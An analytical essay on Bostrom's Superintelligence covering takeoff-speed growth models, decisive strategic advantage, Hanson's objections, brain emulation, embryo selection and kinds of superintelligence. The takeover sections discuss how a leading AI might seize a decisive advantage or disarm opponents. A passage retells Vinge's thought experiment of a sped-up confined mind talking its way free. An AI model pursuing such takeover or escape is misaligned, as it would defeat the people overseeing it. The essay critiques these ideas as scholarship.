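Bostrom admits that a fast or moderate takeoff has no historical precedent (p. 65). Even the Industrial Revolution took decades to centuries. He still expects an "explosive" takeoff, and concludes that a fast or moderate one is more likely than a slow one (p. 77). This forecast is weaker than it sounds, because "moderate" includes takeoffs that last for years.

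His argument uses a simple equation (p. 65):

Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system. It can come from the project's staff, the rest of the world or the system itself. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative", because nobody has said how to measure the quantities in it. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 6*, a post for the book's online reading group, says it is true by definition. Evidence for a fast takeoff therefore has to come from how effort and difficulty would change as a machine passed human level, not from the equation itself.

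Bostrom expects the effort put into improving an AI system to grow in two stages (p. 74). First, a promising system attracts more money and researchers. Later, it may reach what he calls the crossover, after which it does most of the work of improving itself. Each improvement then adds to the effort available for the next.

### Two growth curves

A small example shows how much takeoff speed depends on recalcitrance. Suppose a system past the crossover has an intelligence, *I*, of 1 and uses all of it to improve itself, so optimization power equals *I*. The constant *k*, which sets the timescale, is 12 months.

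If recalcitrance stays constant at *k*, then d*I*/d*t* = *I*/*k*. The solution is *I* = e^(*t*/*k*), so intelligence grows exponentially, like compound interest. It doubles every *k* × ln 2 months, or about every 8.3 months when *k* = 12.

Now suppose each gain in intelligence makes the next easier, so that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Dividing *I* by *k*/*I* gives d*I*/d*t* = *I*²/*k*, whose solution is *I* = 12/(12 − *t*). The first doubling takes 6 months, the second 3, and the third 1.5. The formula has no finite value at 12 months.

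| Months since the start | Intelligence with constant recalcitrance | Intelligence with falling recalcitrance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.1 | 4 |
| 11 | 2.5 | 12 |
| 11.9 | 2.7 | 120 |

With constant recalcitrance, a thousandfold increase takes almost seven years. With falling recalcitrance it takes just under one.

In Bostrom's own illustration (p. 76), people outside the system supply a constant amount of effort before the crossover, and falling recalcitrance lets the system double its capability every 18 months. At the crossover, the system contributes as much effort as the people do, which doubles the total. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, and a thousandfold increase takes 17.9 months.

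Intelligence would not become infinite, and Bostrom notes that growth would slow as the system approached physical limits, if not sooner. The model's other simplifications matter more. It treats intelligence as a single number and assumes that a system twice as intelligent does twice as much useful research. Bostrom chose to make recalcitrance fall as 1/*I* for his example, and nobody has measured it. The model also leaves out rivals, the time needed to build factories, and experiments that take a fixed time to run. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer whose objection Grace reports, thinks that faster thought would speed up progress only a little, because slower processes would soon hold it back.

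Both curves come from a system that improves itself, but one takes about seven times as long as the other to reach a thousand. So self-improvement alone doesn't show that a takeoff would be fast. Bostrom concludes from the model only that feedback tends to make a takeoff faster than it would otherwise be (p. 77).

### Would improvement be easy?

Bostrom gives several reasons why improving an AI might become easy at around human level (pp. 69–73). Programmers might lack one key idea for years, and once they found it, the AI might jump from below human level to far above it. The AI might also gain quickly from things that already exist, such as spare computers. A program that ran on a single PC could get thousands of times more computing power for about a million dollars. Or a machine that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but at a computer's speed, might master the Library of Congress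 within weeks.

Bostrom calls a stock of unused resources like this an "overhang". It could be hardware, content such as the internet or, less probably, algorithms people had already designed.

Grace doubts that these resources would still be unused. An AI that could read extremely fast would presumably have read most of the internet on its way to human level, and if extra hardware is cheap and useful, the project would probably have bought it already. The prediction about content was a good one, since developers went on to train language models on a large share of the public internet long before the models were as capable as people.

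Grace also thinks two of Bostrom's arguments about algorithms show only that people might fail to notice progress. One, which he quotes from Yudkowsky (p. 70), is that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein looks huge to people but is tiny on a scale of all possible minds. An AI moving slowly up this scale might seem stupid for years and then pass the whole human range within a month. That would surprise people, but it wouldn't mean the AI had become easier to improve.

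This leaves the growth in effort, where the main question is how close the crossover is to human level. Grace gives the example of Google making web search 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working time on searches, this saves them 0.05% of their time, far too little to set off noticeable feedback. A project reaches the crossover only when it supplies most of what it needs for its own improvement, whereas real companies depend on the rest of the world for nearly everything.

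Extra money may not help much either. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980 and then fell, but Grace found surprisingly little relationship between the funding and several measures of technical progress. Evidence from one industry isn't conclusive, but Bostrom has no figures of his own for how much investment would speed up AI. He makes a reasonable case that a takeoff could be fast, but a much weaker one that it probably would be.

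### What Yudkowsky had already argued

The mathematician I. J. Good predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, before Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote about the idea. In Good's account, an "ultraintelligent" machine designs a better machine, which could then do the same. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* quotes Good's passage and cites Yudkowsky's 2001 work for the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the term "seed AI" for the modest first system that starts the process (p. 266).

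In their 2008 blog debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky called very rapid self-improvement "going foom". They debated it again in person in June 2011. The Institute published the exchange as an e-book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, in 2013, so Bostrom could easily consult it while finishing *Superintelligence*.

Hanson expected AI to transform the world gradually, through many inventions by many people, much as industry had. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a later account of the debate, gives the example of gears leading to steam engines and then to railways. Yudkowsky expected a sudden change. In *Hard Takeoff*, one of his posts from the debate, he placed it at the point where an AI could do AI theory the way human researchers do, rather than just rewrite its own code.

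Yudkowsky's turning point is close to Bostrom's crossover, but Yudkowsky defined it by what the AI understands, while Bostrom defines it by how much of the work the AI does. Outsiders could check Bostrom's version more easily, at least in principle.

Yudkowsky's *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) is an even closer precedent for the growth model. Yudkowsky first imagines a man who buys a bond and spends the interest. His income rises once and then stays level. If he reinvests the interest, his wealth grows exponentially. Yudkowsky then considers the engineers who design computer chips, who already use computers. He guesses that giving them much faster ones would barely change the 18 months it took for computing power to double.

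Next he supposes that the engineers are software running on the chips they design. Each time the chips double in speed, so do the engineers, and the next doubling takes half as long. Yudkowsky writes this as d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, where *y* is the total time the engineers have experienced. Since the chips' speed, *s*, equals e^*y*, the equation becomes d*s*/d*t* = *s*². Apart from the constant, this is the same as the equation for falling recalcitrance.

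Bostrom cites the post in an endnote (p. 274) as discussing "a similar example". He attaches the note to the case of constant recalcitrance, but the post also contains a version of the runaway case. His main change is to count the effort of people outside the system, without which the model would have no crossover.

Yudkowsky didn't think his example was realistic, and complained that it left out the interesting problem by making minds faster but not smarter. In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Hanson called the model "extremely stark" and wrote that it omitted things that even the simplest standard models of economic growth include. He added that several things can each encourage the next in a loop without making growth accelerate. Yudkowsky agreed that most self-improving programs wouldn't take off. For example, a compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers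 can run) can make itself faster once and then have nothing left to improve.

The Institute also used the idea of an overhang. The wiki entry *AI Takeoff* lists it among Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a sudden takeoff. Bostrom distinguishes overhangs in hardware, content and algorithms, but doesn't say where the term came from.

By 2013 Yudkowsky wanted a more careful theory. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) made "returns on cognitive reinvestment" the central quantity, meaning how much a mind gains by using its abilities to improve itself. Recalcitrance is roughly the inverse, since improvement is easy where the returns are high. Yudkowsky proposed that each side in the debate write down the return curves it believed in, so that historical evidence could prove the curves wrong. *New report*, which announced the paper, lists questions the paper covers, including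 whether an explosion would happen within one project or across the whole economy. The announcement also calls the minimum conditions for an explosion a "great open uncertainty" and suggests that they fall far short of Good's ultraintelligent machine.

The central argument of chapter 4 therefore comes from the Institute, which drew on Good. Bostrom adopted the feedback loop, the growth model, the overhang and the comparison of the village idiot with Einstein. He added the distinction between effort and difficulty, a clearer definition of the turning point, and an account of what governments could do at each speed. These additions make the argument easier to examine, but they don't provide the historical test Yudkowsky had asked for.

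### From a lead to a singleton

A fast takeoff matters because it might give one project a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as a lead large enough for "complete world domination" (p. 78). To estimate how far ahead a leading project might be, he looks at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union raced to develop (pp. 80–81).

| Technology | Approximate gap between the two superpowers |
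|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months |

Even a one-month lead, the gap in human spaceflight, would let a project finish a week-long takeoff before its rival began. A thirty-year takeoff would overlap with the rival's even if the lead were as long as the longest gap. Bostrom thinks either outcome is possible for takeoffs lasting months or a few years (p. 82).

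But even if two projects' takeoffs overlap, the projects can end up far apart. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it. A project with a six-month lead would become superintelligent three months before its rival reached the crossover. He compares the projects to two cyclists climbing a hill, where the gap widens once the leader starts down the other side.

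Suppose a rival follows the same growth curve as the leader, six months behind. With constant recalcitrance and *k* at 12 months, the leader is always about 1.6 times as intelligent as the rival, which might not be decisive. With falling recalcitrance, the rival's intelligence has only just reached 2 when the leader's reaches 1,000.

If everything happens ten times more slowly, so that *k* is 120 months, but the lead is still six months, the leader's advantage under constant recalcitrance shrinks to about 5%. With falling recalcitrance, the rival reaches nearly 20 by the time the leader reaches 1,000. A slower takeoff narrows the gap in both cases because six months is a smaller part of the process. This makes it more likely that several powers survive. Yet if growth accelerates sharply enough, one project could still pull far ahead after a decade of near-equality.

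The calculation assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, although imitation usually helps those behind catch up. Bostrom replies that a project too far behind might be unable to use what it copied (p. 79). An AI would also have no disgruntled employees to sell its secrets, but he concedes in an endnote (p. 275) that it might be especially easy to steal, since thieves could carry it away on a memory stick.

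A project with a decisive advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom introduced the concept in a 2006 paper. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, an AI, or a set of strong, self-enforcing global rules (p. 83). A singleton could also form later, from a world that began with several superintelligent powers.

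The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons for four years and didn't take over the world. Bostrom suggests why an AI might be less restrained (pp. 87–89). People rarely stake everything they have on an even chance of doubling it. Conspirators worry that a smaller group among them will seize power next, and conquest by nuclear war would have done enormous harm. An AI might have no such aversion to risk, no internal factions, and technology that could disarm its opponents without killing anyone, though whether it would try to take over depends on its goals.

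Some members of the reading group thought history did contain cases of a small group winning such an advantage. In the comments on *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), one of them cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that these conquests owed much to European diseases and large numbers of local allies. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, replied that an AI could find human allies too, for instance by advising one side in a war. The allies make the comparison more useful, since a takeover needn't pit one machine against everybody else. The comparison is still limited, because the Spanish didn't have to invent their advantages in secret.

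### Hanson's objection

Hanson reviewed *Superintelligence* on his blog in 2014 and wrote that it had the same problem as Yudkowsky's views. He objected to the idea of a "local" explosion, in which a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources builds a machine that at first usually loses to one person with ordinary tools. Within weeks, the machine is powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson did not dispute that machines would eventually be better than people at almost every mental task, or that they might make the whole economy grow much faster.

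It is hard to see how a single project could improve so much faster than everyone else combined. The rest of the world is already trying hard to write better software, and if better software helps the project write better software still, it should help other people in the same way. The project could keep its discoveries secret, but then it couldn't sell them and would lose the income it needed to grow.

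Hanson's objection rests on a different view of intelligence. To him, the word is just a name for being good at many mental tasks on average, and a mind does these tasks by combining many specialised modules. Evolution gave people a rich set of them, and programmers have slowly built their own over seventy years. A machine that could outdo the whole world at innovation would probably need much better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thought this was far more than a project the size of those that built nuclear weapons or rockets could produce.

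Hanson was also sceptical of two shortcuts a project might take. The first was to discover a much better architecture, or overall design for an AI. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference. Getting many details right mattered more. The second shortcut was to specialise in innovation itself, but he doubted there was much general theory of innovation to find. He thought most progress in software had waited for cheaper hardware.

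Hanson compared Bostrom to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that something powerful called "industry" is coming, and that it involves iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry by himself and waving it in the town square while everyone bows, but industry actually took thousands of inventions in thousands of places. Hanson allowed that emulated brains might bring a more sudden gain, since a brain emulation that almost works is not much use.

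Hanson later added that the book contained much thoughtful analysis of what would follow from an explosion, but that Bostrom had assumed one was likely enough to be worth analysing. This is too harsh, because chapter 4 argues that it is. Hanson's "few weeks" is also shorter than Bostrom needs, since a six-month lead is enough in the example of a year-long takeoff. But Hanson is right that Bostrom says little about why the rest of the world wouldn't keep up.

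Bostrom's partial answer is that the outside world may have far more research ability than one project, but most of it isn't directed at improving that project's system (p. 75). After the crossover, the system does most of the work of improving itself and needn't share the results. If intelligence depends more on a few general methods than on thousands of separate modules, discovering one such method could matter more than all the research done elsewhere.

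Grace has a good reply on Hanson's behalf. Before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes, by definition, from outside. This suggests the outside world is improving at a similar rate, so something else must put the project ahead before its own feedback begins.

The reading group also discussed how large the lead would have to be. By one estimate, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter thought this was too demanding, because controlling a few crucial things, such as armies, might be enough. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, answered that even a 1,000-fold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. A government could also confiscate a successful company's assets by force.

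Christiano still accepted that a very fast jump in capability could give one project a decisive advantage, especially if it took most people by surprise. If AI research suddenly became much more valuable than everything else, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might hold 90% of what mattered. Without a jump like that, he saw little reason to treat AI differently from other technologies. This distinction seems right, because Hanson's objection is strongest against a small project that improves steadily and weakest against one that makes an unexpected discovery.

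Hanson could use the same objection against both Yudkowsky and Bostrom, which is good evidence that they shared a premise. He had argued with Yudkowsky for years and knew that side of the debate better than almost anyone. But he was objecting to the idea that one project would win, and Bostrom also explored what would happen if no single project did.

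## Brain emulation and biological routes to superintelligence

Arguments about takeoff start with a machine that already matches an ordinary person. In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how such a machine might be built and whether people could become superintelligent without one.

### Five routes

Bostrom thinks some routes are much more promising than others (pp. 50–51):

| Route | How it would work | What Bostrom expects |
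|---|---|---|
| AI | People write software that thinks | Fairly likely to arrive first, though nobody knows how long it will take |
| Whole brain emulation | Researchers copy a particular brain into software | Will probably work eventually, with some chance of being first |
| Biological enhancement | Parents select embryos, or people use drugs and better nutrition | Feasible but slow, and at best a weak form of superintelligence |
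| Brain–computer interfaces | Surgeons connect brains to computers | Unlikely to produce superintelligence |
| Networks and organizations | Many minds learn to work together better | Mostly a help in solving other problems |

Bostrom expects AI to arrive before whole brain emulation even if emulation research goes well, because researchers would understand parts of the brain well enough to build "neuromorphic" (brain-inspired) AI long before they could copy a whole one. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he adds that a crude emulation, with a distorted and only roughly human mind, would probably come before an accurate one. In the same article, he describes enhancing human biology first as perhaps the most attractive path, though he considers AI the most likely one.

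Experts disagreed sharply about emulation. Bostrom and the philosopher Vincent Müller asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let them choose more than one. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, an online reading group post, 46% of respondents at conferences on human-level AI chose emulation, while none of the respondents from the hundred most cited AI researchers did.

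Bostrom argues against brain–computer interfaces (pp. 44–48) partly on medical grounds, since implants can cause infections and bleeding. He also doubts that a healthy person would gain much from one. The retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits a second, and the slow step is making sense of that information. One brain also couldn't easily download another's knowledge, because each brain stores what it knows in its own way.

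### How to copy a brain

Bostrom describes emulation in three steps:

1. Scan a brain in great detail. This would probably mean preserving it after death, cutting it into very thin slices and imaging them with electron microscopes.
2. Turn the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its connections, identifies what type of cell it is and estimates how it behaves.
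3. Run the model on a powerful enough computer, with a simulated body and surroundings or a robot body.

Most of the technical detail comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom 2008), the roadmap that followed FHI's 2007 workshop. Its central idea is that researchers could copy a brain without understanding how it produces thought, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language they can't read. They would still have to know how the individual parts work and which details they could safely leave out.

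This last requirement may be the hardest to satisfy. Software can imitate an old computer without modelling the currents in its circuits, because only the ones and zeros matter. Brain emulation similarly depends on there being a scale below which the details don't affect what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if no such scale exists.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain might be emulated, from whole mental functions down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop that led to the paper, most participants thought the right level was between the fourth and the sixth. The fourth covers how neurons are connected and when they fire. The fifth adds electrical currents and the channels that carry them, and the sixth adds the concentrations of chemicals such as neurotransmitters.

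The participants thought this would take scans with a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Each point in such a scan covers 1,250 cubic nanometres, so a human brain of 1.2 litres, or 1.2 × 10²⁴ cubic nanometres, would take about 10²¹ points. At one byte per point, the raw scan would fill roughly a billion one-terabyte drives, so the software would probably have to compress the images as it went along.

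*Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala 2012) reports the roadmap's estimate that running a brain emulation in real time would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ calculations per second. The range spans a factor of ten million, mainly because nobody knows how much detail matters. On 2008 trends, a million dollars would buy the lowest speed in about 2019 and the highest in about 2044. The 2019 date was too optimistic, at least for high-precision arithmetic. Frontier, the first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ on the standard benchmark, did so in 2022 and cost around $600 million.

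An emulation could also succeed to different degrees. The roadmap's lower levels of success include a model that shows brain-like activity, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A better one would behave and learn like a human, though not like anyone in particular. An emulation would keep most of one person's memories and skills only at a still higher level.

### How far emulation has got

Bostrom illustrates the difficulty with a roundworm, *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Biologists have had a map of the neurons' connections since the mid-1980s. But the map doesn't show how strong each connection is, or whether it makes the next neuron more or less likely to fire, and researchers still lack a complete emulation of the worm.

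Brain mapping has advanced considerably since the book. In October 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, about 139,000 neurons. A team led by Philip Shiu built a simplified model from the map and correctly predicted which neurons respond to sugar and set off feeding. The model works at about the fourth level of detail, so it is some evidence that the lower end of the workshop's range can capture simple behaviour. We can't tell from it whether that level would preserve a person's memories.

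In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about half a billion connections. The team had also recorded the activity of around 75,000 neurons there while the mouse was alive. This helps with the worm problem because researchers can compare the wiring with what the cells did. A human brain is more than a million times larger than the mapped volume. Carboncopies, a nonprofit that promotes emulation research, describes plans for a thoroughly revised roadmap.

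Bostrom was more confident that emulation would not succeed soon than that AI would not (p. 36), because emulation needed several technologies that didn't exist yet. That prediction has held up well. Emulation would also come with more warning than AI, because a project that can't yet emulate a mouse brain is unlikely to emulate a human brain unexpectedly.

### Choosing among embryos

The biological route that Bostrom examines most closely is embryo selection. Fertility clinics often create several embryos for one couple. If a genetic test could predict intelligence, the parents could choose the embryo with the highest score. The book's table of possible gains (p. 37) comes from a paper by Shulman and Bostrom, "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement":

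| Selection | Maximum gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | Less than 130 |

The first four rows follow from assuming that the embryos' predicted IQs form a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 7.5 points. The best of two random draws from this curve is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 4.2 points (0.56 × 7.5). The best of ten is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, the best of a hundred 2.51, and the best of a thousand 3.24. Going from ten embryos to a thousand therefore only about doubles the gain.

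IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population. If half of the variation comes from genes whose effects simply add up, and half of that occurs between siblings, the standard deviation among embryos is 15 × √(½ × ½), or 7.5 points. This figure is optimistic because it assumes a test that reads all of those genetic effects perfectly. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which extends the paper, uses a more modest estimate of what common genetic variants can predict and finds an upper limit of 9 points for the best of ten embryos. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a critical blog post, puts the gain at 6 points, about half the figure in the book.

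A few points per child would be useful but would not produce a superintelligence. Shulman and Bostrom expected selection on its own to have significant but probably not drastic effects over the next fifty years. Much larger gains would require iterated embryo selection, which *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia-style entry, breaks down into four steps:

1. Test a group of embryos and select the best.
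2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, within six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have built up.

Ten generations of selection would then take a few years instead of a few centuries. The gains would shrink as useful variation ran out, which is why the table gives only upper limits for repeated selection. It is also unclear what an IQ of 200 would mean, since psychologists design IQ tests around existing people.

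The second step is the main technical obstacle. The median forecast in the entry puts the first birth from sperm or eggs made this way in the 2030s. Even if clinics used the technique immediately, the children would need around twenty years to grow up and start doing research. That delay is a large part of why Bostrom gives biology a supporting role.

### What the Institute had written about these routes

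In a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) considers a proposal that might appeal to someone nervous about AI: scanning human beings into computers and gradually making them smarter. He finds it implausible that this could happen before AI is built. Researchers would have been learning how brains work for years before the technology could scan one in such detail, and the computers would be far more powerful than an AI needed. He argues that building a Boeing 747 would be easier than enlarging a living bird step by step, without killing it, until it was as big and fast as a 747, and he compares the scanning plan to enlarging the bird.

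This is close to Bostrom's reason for expecting AI to arrive before emulation, so the most important prediction in his survey of routes had a precedent in the Institute's best-known text. But Yudkowsky was discussing emulations that somebody also had to upgrade, which would take a deep understanding of the brain. Bostrom takes more seriously what an ordinary human mind could do as software, without any redesign.

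Others at the Institute took emulation seriously too. Sotala, then a research associate there, treats emulations (or "uploads") and artificial general intelligence as two types of digital mind and compares their advantages over people. Both can run on faster hardware, and a mind only 10% faster than its rivals would gain more than an extra month of thinking every year. Both could also copy themselves, without the decades it takes to raise and educate a child. But an AI's designers could make it easy to modify, whereas an upload would inherit the tangled structure of a brain. An AI might also need far less computing power, since it could use any method that worked instead of reproducing biology.

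Anna Salamon and Shulman saw emulation as a possible stepping stone. In her 2011 talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which presented their joint work, Salamon recommended the Oxford roadmap and argued that a world of emulations would not last, because if human researchers can design an AI, emulated researchers can do it faster. She thought emulation would probably improve the chances of a good outcome, but was unsure whether anyone could make it arrive first. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, she reports an informal poll at a workshop during the Institute's 2009 summit, in which the vast majority of participants believed emulation would be a safer route to advanced AI.

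Even so, the Institute's main argument didn't depend on emulation. "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import", a 2012 overview by Muehlhauser and Salamon, defends three claims about AI: that it may reach human level this century, that vastly superhuman AI may soon follow, and that this could destroy everything people value. The Institute also published Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganism* (2010), on why groups of copied minds might evolve to sacrifice themselves for one another. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson calls this an "auxiliary argument" to the Institute's main one. The paper attracted so little attention that someone complained in a LessWrong post, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, that nobody had discussed it on the site, which Yudkowsky had founded.

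The Institute had also covered the biological routes. The Uncertain Future, a website it built, let visitors enter their own probabilities for future technologies and calculated what these implied about when AI would arrive. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* page distinguishes AI that copies the brain from AI based on a theory of intelligence, and explains iterated embryo selection in detail. *Question 9*, on the same site, adds drugs and brain–computer interfaces. These pages mention four of Bostrom's five routes, all but networks and organizations. The book adds a comparison of how far each route could go and a reasoned guess about which would reach superintelligence first.

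### Whose work was it?

The embryo table shows how hard it is to divide credit between the two institutes. Shulman was a research fellow at the Institute when he wrote the paper with Bostrom, as MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) notes. The announcement also says the Institute first described iterated embryo selection in 2009. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman personally, though a comment on the entry, citing Gwern, says an essentially identical idea already existed.

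An Oxford notice for Shulman's seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, describes him as an independent scholar supported by the Institute. Three years before *Superintelligence*, Salamon and Bostrom (2011) summarized the Institute's case in *The Intelligence Explosion*, an abstract for a planned book chapter. It argued that a powerful AI could wipe people out without hating them. Muehlhauser and Salamon later used the same title for the Institute's 2012 overview, which originally had Salamon and Bostrom as its authors.

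These ideas are better credited to people than to institutions. Embryo selection is mostly Shulman's contribution, developed with Bostrom, so it is evidence that the book draws on the Institute, but not that it draws on Yudkowsky. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote the technical account of emulation, though the idea of uploading a mind is older than either institute. Before the Institute existed, Bostrom had already discussed software that worked like a biological brain, and how soon neuroscience might make it possible, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998).

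### Did the other routes matter?

AI is now far ahead of the other four routes, as Bostrom expected, and it needed little help from emulation. Today's leading systems use artificial neural networks, which are partly inspired by the brain, but they learned from text and other data rather than from brain scans.

One could therefore cut the twenty pages on the other routes without weakening the argument that AI is dangerous. Bostrom's first reason for including them was that having several routes makes superintelligence more likely eventually, because one can succeed if another fails. That matters less when one route is going so well. He also warned that the other routes would not make AI irrelevant (p. 50), since smarter people would probably build AI sooner.

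His other reason has held up better. The route could affect the outcome even if every route ended with AI, because smarter people might also build AI more safely. Two later chapters, one on economies of copied minds and one on which technologies should be developed first, depend on this survey of routes.

Yudkowsky has since become more interested in the biological route. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), a blog post in favour of human intelligence amplification, he now suggests amplification as a main way for humanity to avoid being killed by AI, or perhaps the main one. This is compatible with his old prediction that AI would win the race, because the proposal depends on people first delaying AI. Amplification by embryo selection would require a delay of at least twenty years for the children to grow up.

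## Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

The routes in chapter 2 lead to different kinds of mind. An emulated brain on a fast computer would think like a person, only quicker. Better networks would make a group more capable without changing the individual minds in it. In chapter 3, Bostrom sorts the possibilities into speed, collective and quality superintelligence (pp. 52–57).

A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but many times faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists today across many very general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a person and "vastly qualitatively smarter".

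Quality is the hardest of these to picture, so Bostrom compares people with other animals. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power than we do, and ants live in large, orderly societies, but none of them can plan a bridge. Something in the design of the human brain makes the difference. He also mentions people with congenital amusia, who can't recognise a simple tune but otherwise think normally. Other people evidently have special circuits for music, and there may be equally useful circuits that no human has. A mind with a new talent as valuable as language would be a quality superintelligence.

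Suppose a problem would take a good researcher 10,000 days, or about 27 years, and each day's work depends on the previous day's results. A collective of 10,000 such researchers would finish no sooner, because they couldn't work on the steps in parallel. A speed superintelligence, such as a copy of the researcher's mind running 10,000 times faster, would finish in a day. A quality superintelligence might find a much shorter route. If one of the steps requires an idea that no human brain can form, only the quality superintelligence will finish.

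Bostrom's example is Proust, who wrote *In Search of Lost Time* in a cork-lined bedroom (p. 58). Bostrom doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce anything as good.

### A millennium in a working day

A mind running a million times faster than ours would live through a year in about 31.6 seconds and a millennium in 8.8 hours, which Bostrom rounds to one working day (p. 53). At 10,000 times our speed, a four-hour afternoon would give it more than four and a half years, enough for a PhD thesis.

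The outside world would seem almost to have stopped. Bostrom imagines watching a dropped teacup sink towards the floor for several hours, though this is an overestimate. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would feel like 75 minutes at a 10,000-fold speedup. Long-distance communication would also seem slow. Light needs about 0.07 seconds to reach the other side of the planet, so a mind with a millionfold speedup would wait over 18 hours for its message to arrive, and as long again for the answer. Bostrom therefore expects very fast minds that work together to move into the same building.

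Yudkowsky gave nearly the same illustration in his 2008 chapter, with a year of thought every 31 seconds and a millennium in eight and a half hours. Bostrom cites the chapter in an endnote (p. 270) as a source for the claim that physics allows such a speedup. For example, light travels more than a million times faster than signals in the brain, and transistors switch more than a million times faster than neurons fire.

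The idea also predates Yudkowsky. Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called a sped-up human mind "weak superhumanity" and used it to argue that nobody could safely lock up a superintelligence. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over a few years, each lasting about half a minute for the masters, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to free the prisoner.

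Vinge thought speed was less interesting than "strong superhumanity", which would be a different kind of mind. To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a thousand years of doggy living, in a dog's mind run at very high speed, would add up to one human insight. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between speed and quality superintelligence. Vinge also suggested that computer networks and their users might together become a superhuman entity, and that researchers should think of a well-connected team as a "combination organism". His essay therefore described some version of all three forms two decades before Bostrom's book.

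Yudkowsky and Bostrom both drew on Vinge for this topic. Yudkowsky's chapter quotes Vinge's passage about the dog, and Bostrom's endnotes credit Vinge with the term for fast minds.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought the book's first three chapters were the best survey of their subject he had seen. But in *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), he objects that running faster only saves time. If machine B is ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do anything B can do, but it takes ten times as long.

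Bostrom partly concedes this in an endnote (pp. 271–272). With unlimited time and scrap paper, he writes, an average person could carry out any computation that a superintelligence could. He answers that what matters is how much a mind can do with limited memory in a reasonable time. Ten times is also a small speedup. At a million times, the slower machine would need more than 2,700 years to match one day of the faster one's work, which is too long to wait in a war or a technology race.

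Davis is right, though, that speed alone doesn't give a mind ideas it could never have had, which is the point Vinge made with his example of the dog. Speed also doesn't make slow experiments finish sooner. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* pointed out that a drug developer would still have to follow patients for years to learn a treatment's long-term effects.

Davis also complains that Bostrom treats intelligence as a single quantity. Chapter 3 answers this well by describing ways for a mind to be better that don't fit on one scale. But Bostrom abandons that answer in chapter 4, where he needs it, by putting them all on one scale in his growth equation.

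### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom uses "direct reach" to mean what a form of superintelligence can do by itself. He doubts that the three forms have a definite order of direct reach (p. 58), because the order depends on factors such as how fast the speed superintelligence is and how large the collective is. All else being equal, speed superintelligence suits tasks with long chains of steps, and collective superintelligence suits tasks that can be divided up or that need many kinds of expertise. Quality superintelligence is "in some vague sense" the most capable, because it could solve problems that are beyond the other two.

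"Indirect reach" also includes whatever a superintelligence could do by first building the other forms. Bostrom thinks all three forms are equal in this respect:

1. Given time, any form could develop the technology to create the other two.
2. It could then have them do whatever it couldn't do itself.
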